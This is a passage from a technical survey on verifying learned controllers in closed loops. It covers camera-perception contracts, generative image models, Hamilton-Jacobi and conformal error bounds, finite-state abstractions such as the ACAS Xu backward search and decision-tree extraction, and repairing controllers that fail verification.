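In the toy loop, x′ = x − 0.5y lies in [−1, 1] exactly when y lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. These limits define the most permissive contract for the invariant [−1, 1]. At x = 1 the contract allows estimates from 0 to 4, so the camera may overestimate the state by up to 3 but underestimate it by at most 1. A single error bound of 1 would hide this difference, which a tester can use to decide what kind of mistake to look for at the edge.

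Tools can check correctness because it involves only the controller, the plant and M, whereas conformance involves the camera. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about" the function from states to images, and they test conformance statistically, using simulations of a lane-keeping car and of a robot that drives between rows of crops. Their method uses regression on data to place the centre of each permitted set, then makes the set as large as safety allows. Under some conditions the real perception system matched the contract over 90 per cent of the time. In other parts of the state space the match was poor, and there the proof covers a perception system noticeably different from the real one.

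Miao and colleagues used a contract in reverse, to infer the possible states from an estimate. The true state is unknown during operation, but an estimate y narrows it to the states x for which M(x) contains y. In the toy loop, an estimate of 1 means the state lies between −0.5 and 1. Their method learns this reverse map from data and gives the controller the riskiest state in the set. They tested it on 45 simulated driving scenarios in which a vision-based cruise control had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept 33 of them safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance, the part that nobody had proved.

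### Generated images in place of the camera

Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a separate network uses an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

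They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. In a GAN, one network, the generator, learns to generate images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Here the generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting its output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, and the methods of the earlier sections apply to that network.

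Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. When that error is below 10 degrees, the computed set of states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there.

The proof covers exactly the images the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. One rejected generator seemed to produce only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the real runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. The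 narrower range hardly changed the distances to the training images, but choosing it was a human decision about which images the theorem covers. The training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for later work.

Cai and colleagues made the analysis tighter. The original method bounded the steering angle separately from the state, which loses information just as the interval bounds on the toy loop did. It then rounded every set up to whole cells. Cai and colleagues instead put the plant inside the network and chained several steps into one larger network. On the taxiing problem, the final set from the original method was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also introduced an emergency braking problem, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle.

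*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has the most recent results on that problem. For colour images, it replaces the GAN with a world model, a network trained to reproduce what a camera sees. The world model's extra inputs, unlike those of a GAN, stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a range for each input describes a range of conditions. The starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, are divided into 10,000 cells.

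| Image generator | Verification by | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues describe the colour result as resolving over 80 per cent of the state space. That figure includes falsified cells, and the verified share is 47 per cent. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so these cells provide little evidence about the method's limits.

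In the plant model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres. By a rough calculation, nearly a third of the starting region is too close and too fast for any controller to keep the car safe, and this accounts for most of the falsified cells.

The colour result also depends on a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's. Given 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, but only 10 for the original attention network, which has 1.73 million. The smaller network was also less accurate, with distance estimates off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the larger one.

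The world model lets the conditions change freely between frames, 20 times a second, so it includes some image sequences that never occur. It may also leave out images that do occur. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it on simulated frames and state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces.

### Perception error as an opponent

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis needs only a bound on the estimation error, not images. It assumes that at every moment the error takes the most harmful value given the true state. For each starting state, it computes a value V, the smallest safety margin along the worst possible run. A starting state is safe if V is positive.

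For the toy loop, the margin is 1 − |x|. Let V_k be the worst margin over the next k steps. Then V_0(x) = 1 − |x|, and

V_{k+1}(x) = min(1 − |x|, the smallest V_k(0.5x − 0.5e) over all |e| ≤ b).

An error bound of b = 1 is harmless in this loop, but b = 1.2 leaves no safe state. With b = 1.2, the value is negative for |x| > 0.8 after one step, for |x| > 0.4 after two, and everywhere after three. Even from x = 0, the opponent can push the state to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05.

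For a plant that moves continuously, V solves a partial differential equation, which programs solve approximately on a grid of states. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, applied this to aircraft taxiing. They measured the perception network's errors on simulated test images and chose bounds that cover a given share of them. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line, the controller is safe for 20 seconds if the bounds cover up to 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, but not if they cover 99.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues then varied the two steering gains and found controllers that remain safe at 99.7 per cent.

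The remaining 0.32 per cent matters because a run uses many images. If the aircraft used one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would include an error outside the bounds. One such error wouldn't necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the analysis doesn't cover runs that include one. Errors in successive images are rarely independent; a stain on the lens, for example, affects all of them.

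In Lin and colleagues' other example, a lunar rover drives in the dark, and its position estimate drifts by up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it turns its headlights on. They computed how long the rover can safely leave them off. They also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid point, and these simulations missed many unsafe states that the analysis found. In a simplified version of the task, the set-based tool NNV produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. Their method scales poorly with the number of state variables. The taxiing grid has about a million points for three variables, and the same resolution for six would need about a trillion. A grid solution also contains numerical error, which the calculation does not bound.

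### Plants learned from data

Some plants have no usable equations. For example, when a robot pushes an object across a table, the motion depends on friction that nobody has measured everywhere. Engineers then train a network to predict the next state, and tools can verify the loop with this network in place of the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes sound reachable sets for learned plants and controllers, in experiments with up to 72 dimensions.

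As with the quadrotor benchmark whose plant was a trained imitation, such a proof covers the real plant only if someone bounds the difference between the predicted and the actual next state. If the bound is m, the tool adds [−m, m] to every prediction and continues as before. In the toy loop with measurement error, this gives

|x′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5b + m,

so the invariant holds if b + 2m ≤ 1. The two kinds of error share a single budget. A camera that is accurate to 0.6 leaves room for a model error of 0.2.

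Shen and Chou use a single box around the current state to represent sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances, but a box around the starting state does not cover a model that is slightly wrong at every step. In the toy loop, an initial error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.003 after five steps, while a new error of 0.1 at every step builds up to 0.19. Shen and Chou's planner re-measures the state and replans at each step, which limits the build-up in practice but does not prove that the earlier sets were correct.

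Measurements can provide m only when combined with a limit on how fast the plant's behavior varies, because the plant might behave differently between the tested states. Suppose that when x changes, neither the real next state nor the predicted one changes by more than x does. With a measurement every 0.1, each state is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the model error is at most the largest measured error plus 0.1. This limit on the rate of change has to come from physics. The number of measurements also grows quickly with the number of variables. At this spacing, 21 measurements cover the toy interval, but a plant with six such variables needs 21^6, or about 86 million.

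### Bounds with a stated probability

Conformal prediction gives up certainty and in return needs far fewer assumptions. It works as follows for the perception error of a whole run:

1. Record N runs and note the largest error in each.
2. Sort these N numbers and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it b.
3. In a new run from the same source, the largest error is at most b with probability at least 1 − α.

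With 99 runs and α = 0.05, b is the 95th smallest number. The new run's largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so with probability at least 95 per cent it is among the lowest 95. The argument requires no knowledge of the camera or the network, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probabilities.

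A reachability tool can then use b as if it were a certain bound. If b is 0.8, the toy loop stays in [−1, 1] with probability at least 95 per cent, since 0.8 is below the limit of 1. The same method works for a learned plant if the recorded number is the gap between the predicted and the actual next state.

With one number per run, the number of recorded runs needed does not grow with the length of a run. A simpler method bounds the error at each step separately and adds up the failure probabilities, but to reach 95 per cent over 50 steps it needs 99.9 per cent at each step, which requires at least 999 recorded runs instead of 19. The drawback of using one number per run is that the worst moment of a run sets the bound for all its other moments.

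Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound perception errors separately in different regions of the state space, because these errors often depend on the state. Speed, for example, can blur a camera's images. Their program chooses the regions so that the errors enlarge the reachable sets as little as possible. The method extends one from *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which tested it on a simulated car that must climb a hill. Geng and colleagues added a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, and report significantly smaller reachable sets on both systems than with bounds that vary only over time. They assume that the plant's equations are known.

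The 95 per cent conformal bound is a weaker guarantee than the earlier proofs, which held for every initial state. It applies only to starting states drawn at random from the same source as the recorded ones, and all the failures could come from a single corner of the initial set. If they do, an operator who often starts in that corner will see failures far more often than one run in 20.

### When operation leaves the data

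Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose the 99 runs took place in clear weather, and errors reach 1.2 in fog. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation showed that errors this large can drive the toy loop out of [−1, 1] within three steps from any start. The 95 per cent figure still holds for clear weather but does not cover fog, and nothing in the calculation behind it would reveal the problem. A worst-case proof fails in the same way if its bound came from clear-weather data.

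Changing the controller can have the same effect. A new controller steers the plant through different states, where the perception errors may be larger, so runs recorded with the old controller no longer represent the new one's behavior. Retraining a controller to make it easier to verify can thus invalidate the error bound that the verification relies on.

The operating conditions of some systems are never fixed. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables by sonar, in currents that its designers know only partly. Its developers verified the networks that interpret the sonar images, as well as some aspects of the closed loop. They accounted for uncertainty about the environment by computing reachable sets during the mission, using the latest measurements.

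### Vision-language-action models and language-model agents

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model and carries out the actions the model writes, such as running code or sending an email. The state of such an agent includes the text so far, the files and accounts it can change, and every web page it may read. Nobody can list the states that may follow a web search, because they depend on what other people have published.

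Text is hard to verify because it lacks a useful notion of nearness, not because there are so many possible texts. The toy loop has infinitely many states, but its proof is easy because nearby states behave alike, so one calculation covers a whole interval. Texts of 1,000 words over a vocabulary of 50,000 are finite in number, about 10^4699, but no comparable shortcut exists for them. The word "not" can reverse an instruction, and no simple set contains exactly the texts that ask a robot to put down a cup.

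The closed-loop proofs of 2025 and 2026 described above do not come close to covering such a model. The attention network in the braking problem has 1.73 million parameters and was already slow to verify. Vision-language-action models often have billions of parameters and control far more than a brake. There appears to be no published proof that a full-size model of this kind, or a language-model agent, meets a safety specification in every case. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the growth in complexity that made learned robot policies useful also limits confidence in them.

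Claims of verification in this area therefore usually concern something other than the model, such as what a language model has written. LLM2Cert, from the previous section, proves properties of formulas that a language model proposes, and the proofs would be just as valid if a person had written the formulas.

Other proofs cover the software around the model. Suppose an agent can make payments, and a small program blocks any payment that would take the day's total above 1,000 euros. If every payment passes through this program, one at a time, the total never exceeds 1,000 euros. The proof places no limits on the text the language model outputs, so it holds for any model and establishes nothing about the one in use. It cannot show that the agent pays only genuine invoices, because that depends on what is actually owed and the agent sees only text about debts. The same gap arises when a specification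 concerns positions and the controller sees only pixels.

The same division exists in robots without language models. Farrell and colleagues describe a system for grasping space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and checked some with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and others with monitors that ran alongside the robot. Experiments on a physical testbed revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

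### Whether conditional guarantees are worth having

All of these proofs show that the system is safe if an assumption holds. *VISION-SLS (2026)*, a method for designing camera-based controllers, guarantees safety "given a valid overbound" on the perception error. Such guarantees are arguably hollow, because people worry that a car's camera might miss something and the proof assumes that it doesn't. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the problem from verifying the perception network to showing that the contract describes it. Geng and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier Hamilton-Jacobi study for relying on a noise bound chosen by hand, and they consider it an open question whether generated images can stand in for a real environment.

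A conditional proof is still useful because it replaces a vague question with one that a test can answer. No test of manageable size can settle whether a car is safe, but one can check whether the estimate at x = 1 ever falls below 0, which the toy contract shows is the mistake to look for there. The assumption can also help explain failures, as in the 12 scenarios that Miao and colleagues could not correct. Lin and colleagues used their assumption to find better steering gains before any aircraft moved.

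The reply is more convincing when the assumption can be measured. Engineers can check a bound on position error by driving past surveyed markers in the rain. When a generator stands in for the camera, the assumption is that it can produce every relevant image. Pixel distance is a poor measure of this because it has no known relation to safety. A better test would run the perception network on real photographs and check whether its estimates fall within the range it produces for generated images of the same state, which amounts to testing a perception contract. Passing such a test in a simulator would still leave the real camera untested. The objection is strongest for an agent that must pay only genuine invoices, because it is hard even to state an assumption about the text it will read that a test could refute.

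## Building a finite state-transition model of a learned controller

When engineers know the plant's equations and the controller reads the state directly, a tool can replace the continuous loop with a finite state-transition system. It divides the state space into cells, computes which cells the loop can enter from each one, and gives the resulting graph to a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a finite system. Some controllers are already finite. For others, researchers extract a finite substitute from the trained network, but a proof about the substitute applies to the network only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

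### Four cells for the toy loop

Four cells of width 0.5 cover the toy loop's interval [−1, 1]. On each cell both ReLUs are stable, so linear bounds give the next state exactly:

| Cell | States | Next state | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 ≤ x < −0.5 | −0.5 to −0.25 | B |
| B | −0.5 ≤ x < 0 | −0.25 to 0 | B |
| C | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | C |
| D | 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | C |

These four transitions cover every step the loop can take, and none of them leaves [−1, 1], so no run leaves it, however long the run lasts.

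The tool generally adds a transition from one cell to another whenever its over-approximation of the first cell's next states overlaps the second cell. Every real run therefore follows some path through the graph. If no path from an initial cell reaches an unsafe cell, the control loop is safe.

A model checker can also check requirements about the order of events. The engineer labels each cell with facts that hold throughout it, such as "in the goal", and writes the requirement as a condition on sequences of labels. In an example from *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a robot must visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The checker either confirms that every run of the finite system meets the requirement or returns a path that violates it.

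### Transitions that never happen

The toy loop can still be proved safe with interval bounds in place of linear ones. The next states range from 0 to 0.75 for cell D and from −0.25 to 0.5 for cell C, and the other two cells are symmetric. The same bounds failed on the undivided interval, where they gave [−1.5, 1.5]. But on the divided interval, they add a transition from D to itself that the real loop never makes. The graph then contains a path that stays in D forever, so the checker can't prove that the state ever comes within 0.5 of zero.

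Coarse cells cause similar trouble even when the bounds are exact. The true state is within 0.25 of zero after two steps, but the graph shows only that it is in B or C. Halving every cell solves this, because the states between 0.5 and 1 then lead to the cell from 0.25 to 0.5, which leads to the cell from 0 to 0.25.

Smaller cells don't always help. For the plant that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, no grid of upright cells, however fine, can prove that the state stays within a bounded region for unlimited time. A path through the graph can enter a cell at one point and leave it from another, so it can drift outwards a little at every step. A proof would need a finite set of cells that the rotation maps into itself, and none exists because a rotated set of upright cells, like a rotated box, never fits inside the original.

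A path to an unsafe cell may therefore be false, and the tool has to replay it on the real equations before reporting "falsified".

### The cost of counting cells

A quadrotor model has 12 state variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives 10^12 cells. At a microsecond per cell, bounding one step from every cell would take nearly 12 days. If the next states from each cell straddle one boundary in every variable, each cell has 2^12 = 4,096 outgoing transitions, and the graph has about 4 × 10^15 in total.

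Ten divisions are also coarse, since they split a height range of 10 metres into cells a metre tall. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 4,096, which increases the time from 12 days to about 130 years. Researchers call this growth state explosion. Abate describes a trade-off between algorithms that slowly build small abstractions and algorithms that quickly build very large ones.

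Tools can save work by exploring only the cells that the loop can reach from its initial states, or only those from which it can reach an unsafe state.

### Searching backwards from collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole ACAS Xu loop, not just single decisions, by rounding the state before it enters the network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The tool runs the network on each rounded state and records the advisory. It never has to bound the network's output, so the network's size and type hardly matter.

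The search starts from the collisions, defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation:

1. It divides the collision states into 1,267,200 sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the two aircraft fly level or are closing vertically.
2. For each set, it computes the states one second earlier. The aircraft turns at a constant rate between advisories, which makes this a linear calculation.
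3. It runs the network on every rounded state among them, and keeps those for which the network really issues the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts operating.

A path that reaches 60,760 feet is a collision in the rounded system. The tool replays the path without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the tool has found a counterexample for the original networks. Otherwise, it makes the rounding finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a counterexample for the original one.

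It usually found collisions in the original networks within a minute, even though it assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favour the controller. In one case, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the fast intruder comes into range, but too late to avoid a collision. In another, the aircraft is moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. The wrap makes the network's input jump even though the aircraft's positions barely change.

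Random simulation would probably have missed some of the collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically. In the collisions that resulted, the own aircraft flew at no more than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. This proof does not transfer to the original networks, which may issue different advisories for a state and its rounded version. It would apply to the real controller if engineers installed the rounding step on the aircraft, which they think could suit certification. The model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each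 can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a strict proof would have to cover the time between checks.

An earlier forward analysis of a simpler avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, used 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, most of it spent bounding the networks. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's search handled the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two hours of processor time.

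### Controllers that are finite from the start

If the controller assigns one fixed action to each cell, engineers can verify the exact controller they deploy. For the toy plant, suppose the actions in cells A to D are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. From D, the next state lies between 0.125 and 0.625, and from C it lies between −0.125 and 0.375. The other two cells are symmetric, so the loop stays in [−1, 1]. This calculation does not involve a network.

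The transitions from D to C and from D to itself are now both real, since 0.8 leads to 0.425 and 1 leads to 0.625. A path that stays in D forever is still false, because a state that remains in D after one step is at most 0.625, and the next step takes it to 0.25 or less.

The finite controller also performs worse because it can't settle at zero. From a start at 0.1, the state alternates between 0.1 and −0.025 forever.

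*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) measures this kind of drawback on harder tasks. Its controllers compare each input with 63 thresholds and turn the results into bits, which pass through two layers of about 1,024 lookup tables. Each table maps six bits to one, so it needs only 64 entries. Each action variable has its own group of output bits, and the number of ones in the group determines its value. Lookup tables have no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. The finished controller is an exact digital circuit that gives a single action for each cell of the input space defined by the thresholds.

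They trained ten controllers of each kind on five tasks in which a simulated body has to learn to move forward. The table gives the median return, which is the total reward of a run:

| Task | Standard network | Weightless controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The weightless controller loses practically no performance on four of the five tasks. On HalfCheetah it learns to run, but more slowly. A much larger circuit, with 16,384 tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input, raised the return to 10,300. That circuit is harder to verify because dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs into four times as many intervals can multiply the number of cells by 4^17, or about 17 billion.

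Good returns do not prove that a controller is safe, and Kresse and Lampert did not attempt a safety proof for these loops. A finite model can also be very large. The Humanoid controller reads 376 inputs, and dividing each into 64 intervals allows up to 10^679 cells.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, verified weightless controllers on three smaller tasks: cruise control, spacecraft docking and steering a car. Their tool keeps a list of boxes, each inside a single cell, so each box has a single known action. It over-approximates the states reached during and at the end of one control period, then cuts the result along the cell boundaries. If the boxes of one step all lie within those of the step before, they form an invariant set, and the safety proof holds for all time. The tool found an invariant set for all five cruise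 control networks within 200 steps, after changing the actions in some cells.

The analysis failed to prove the car controller safe. The controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the tool found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues say the simulations may have missed a rare event, or the over-approximation may have been too loose.

### Decision trees extracted from a network

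Someone who already has a trained network can extract a simpler controller from it, such as a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests, for example whether the pole's angle is above 0.02, and each leaf, or final node, specifies an action. When each test compares one variable with a constant, every leaf corresponds to a box of states, so the tree is another controller with one action per cell.

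VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, builds such a tree in rounds:

1. The current tree controls the plant while the program records the states it visits. In the first round, the network does this.
2. The program looks up the network's action in each of these states.
3. It trains a new tree on all the states collected so far, and gives more weight to those in which a wrong action would cost more reward.

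The tree has to take control because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit. The weighting keeps the tree small. For the video game Pong, with ball and paddle positions as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. Smaller trees may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

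Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified Pong. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies again each time it returns. The SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle oscillates and misses it. The proof succeeded when they either added a node to the tree or lengthened the paddle, and it took less than five seconds. They also proved that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart, but only for ten steps and with linearised equations.

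None of these results transfers to the original network. The network did not lose from the starting position that defeated the tree, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it loses from other positions. A tree and a network can both score perfectly in tests and still differ in states the tests never reached.

A proof does transfer if it allows for the difference between the two controllers and someone bounds that difference. For example, the four-cell controller above is a small decision tree, and the toy network's action never differs from the tree's by more than 0.125. With this error added, the next state lies between 0 and 0.75 when starting in D and between −0.25 and 0.5 when starting in C, so the safety proof covers the toy network too. A verifier can establish the 0.125 bound from a single pass through the network.

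The condition is stricter for controllers that choose among a few actions, such as left and right, because the network must agree with the tree in every state the loop can reach. The two will probably disagree near the edges of the leaves, because the network's boundaries need not be straight. The proof can still succeed if it allows both actions in the strips where they disagree.

### Controllers with memory

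A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its memory h, from one step to the next. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes such a controller with two functions. One updates h from its old value and the current measurement, and the other computes the action from h.

The memory belongs to the state, because without it the state does not determine what happens next. Suppose the toy controller reacts to the previous measurement instead of the current one:

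x′ = x − 0.5h, h′ = x.

From x = 1, the next state is 0.5 if the memory h is 1, but 1.5 if h is −1, which breaks the specification. If the memory starts at 0, a run from x = 1 continues with 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and never leaves [−1, 1]. A proof therefore has to show that the pair x = 1, h = −1 never occurs, so it needs cells for pairs of x and h.

In this example, h has a clear meaning. According to *A2* (2019), a paper on rejecting disturbances, a trained network's memory is often a high-dimensional vector of continuous values, and training gives its coordinates no particular meaning. The toy controller could store h = −3x and compute u = h/6, and its actions would be the same. A network with many memory values can store any invertible mixture of them and undo the mixing later, and no test of its behaviour could tell these versions apart. Positions and speeds have units and physical limits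 that help an engineer choose sensible cells, but memory values do not. Dividing each of 64 memory values into just two intervals gives 2^64 cells, about 2 × 10^19. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because it remembers only the previous advisory of its own decisions, and that advisory has five possible values.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) makes the controller's memory finite by training a small network to compress it into a few units, each limited to a few values. B units with the values −1, 0 and 1 give at most 3^B memory states, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains, and actual runs may visit far fewer. The result is a Moore machine, a finite automaton with one action attached to each state. The machine for Atari Pong had 380 states. A standard algorithm that merges equivalent states reduced them to 4, and the smaller machine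 still scored 21, the maximum.

The paper calls the quantised network "near equivalent" to the original, which is not enough to transfer a proof. A small difference in memory can grow over many steps until the two controllers act differently. The proof would transfer if the machine and the network chose the same action after every possible sequence of measurements, but proving that is another verification problem over unlimited time. It is simpler to deploy the machine itself, together with the small network that turns measurements into its input symbols. In Pong those measurements are images, so the difficulties of camera input remain.

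### Finite models learned from data

The methods described so far either require equations for the plant or cover only the controller. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a finite model of the whole loop when the plant is unknown and partly random, in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. An encoder network assigns each real state to one of a finite number of codes. A second network predicts the probabilities of moving from one code to another. A third, the distilled policy, chooses actions from the code alone. A model checker can then compute the policy's probability of failure in the finite model.

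How much this probability says about the real plant depends on a bisimulation bound. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and, for every action, the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. No requirement about labels or rewards can then distinguish them. Learned codes are never perfect, so the bound measures how far they are from this ideal:

average distance ≤ (R + γP)/(1 − γ).

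R is the average error in the predicted reward, and P is the average distance between the real and predicted probabilities of the next code. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later events less weight, so a failure after t steps counts as γ^t. The distance limits how much the discounted probability of failure can differ between a real state and its code.

With this formula one can check published results. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training method and tested it on five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. For balancing a pole on a cart, the model had 512 codes and a discounted failure probability of 0.032. The estimated upper limits were 0.005 for R and 0.400 for P, which gives

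(0.005 + 0.99 × 0.400)/0.01 ≈ 40.

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a bound of 40 does not restrict the real failure probability. For the other four tasks, the same calculation gives bounds of between 15 and 68. The finite models may well be accurate, but these bounds don't prove it. To guarantee an average difference below 0.01 for the pole, the errors would have to be about 4,000 times smaller.

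Even a tight bound of this kind would be weaker than the cell-based proofs. It averages over the states the distilled policy visits in the long run, so the error can be much larger in rarely visited states. It assumes that the loop keeps returning to all parts of its state space and that the encoder preserves every label exactly. It also applies only to the distilled policy, not to the original network. Delgrange and colleagues found that the distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals, so replacing the network may reduce performance only slightly. To keep the original network, an engineer would also have to bound how differently the two controllers act.

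## Narrowing, repairing or monitoring what the tools leave unproved

When a tool returns "unknown", an engineer can run several automatic steps before asking a person to judge the open goal. The first steps search further for a proof of the original claim or a counterexample to it. Later steps change the claim to cover fewer starting states, a different controller, or the controller together with a safety device.

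A faulty version of the toy loop shows the difference. Suppose training added a third hidden neuron, so that

u = −0.5x + 3 ReLU(x − 0.8) and x′ = 0.5x + 3 ReLU(x − 0.8).

The new neuron is off up to x = 0.8, so each step still halves the state. Above 0.8 the neuron pushes the state outwards, and starting at x = 1 leads to 1.1, which violates |x| ≤ 1.

| Step | What the engineer can claim afterwards |
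|---|---|
| Find a counterexample | The controller fails from x = 1 |
| Tighten bounds, split, or change tools | The original claim, if the proof now succeeds |
| Shrink the initial set | This controller is safe from every start in [−1, 0.95] |
| Repair the controller | A different controller is safe from every start in [−1, 1] |
| Guard the loop during operation | Controller, guard and backup together are safe from every start in [−1, 1], if the guard acts in time |

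### Looking harder for an answer

A counterexample search usually comes first. Random simulation is the simplest method, but it can miss a small failing region. In the faulty loop, a state that starts at 0.96 stays there, and one that starts any higher drifts outwards until it breaks the limit. Only 2 per cent of the starts are that high, so 100 random runs have about a 13 per cent chance of missing them all. A gradient search does better here because the next state rises with x everywhere. A search that keeps increasing the next state therefore ends at x = 1, a failing start, wherever it begins.

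If the search finds nothing, the engineer can tighten the bounds or split the region. Cutting the faulty loop's interval into pieces of width 0.1 lets the tool prove the one-step condition on every piece except [0.9, 1], so only a twentieth of the original interval remains unproved.

Sometimes a more careful reading of the specification is enough to tighten a bound. In simulations of the competition's simple car model, the car reaches the goal box at the last moment. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach gets a more precise result by evaluating its Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole last time interval.

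A second tool may also succeed where the first did not, as CORA and CROWN-Reach did on the quadrotor. The second tool proves the same claim only if both tools model the loop the same way, including the hold between samples.

### Proving less

Shrinking the initial set leaves the controller unchanged but weakens the proved statement. If the faulty loop starts in [−1, 0.95], its next state is at most 0.925, so it stays in that set forever. The proof does not cover starts outside the set, such as 0.97.

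The start-up procedure must then check the state before it hands control to the network, so that the loop never starts there. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the check must accept only readings of at most 0.85. Such a check is practical when the plant starts from rest in a known position, but much less so when the controller takes over a machine that is already moving.

### Repairing the controller with ReachECO

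In the faulty toy loop, a small change to the controller restores the full claim. Setting the action to −0.5 whenever x is above 0.95 puts the next state between 0.45 and 0.5 and changes nothing else.

Finding such a change is harder when the fatal action comes well before the violation. Kresse and colleagues' repair tool, ReachECO, searches backwards from the violation. It works on controllers that assign one fixed action to each grid cell, such as the weightless controllers described earlier.

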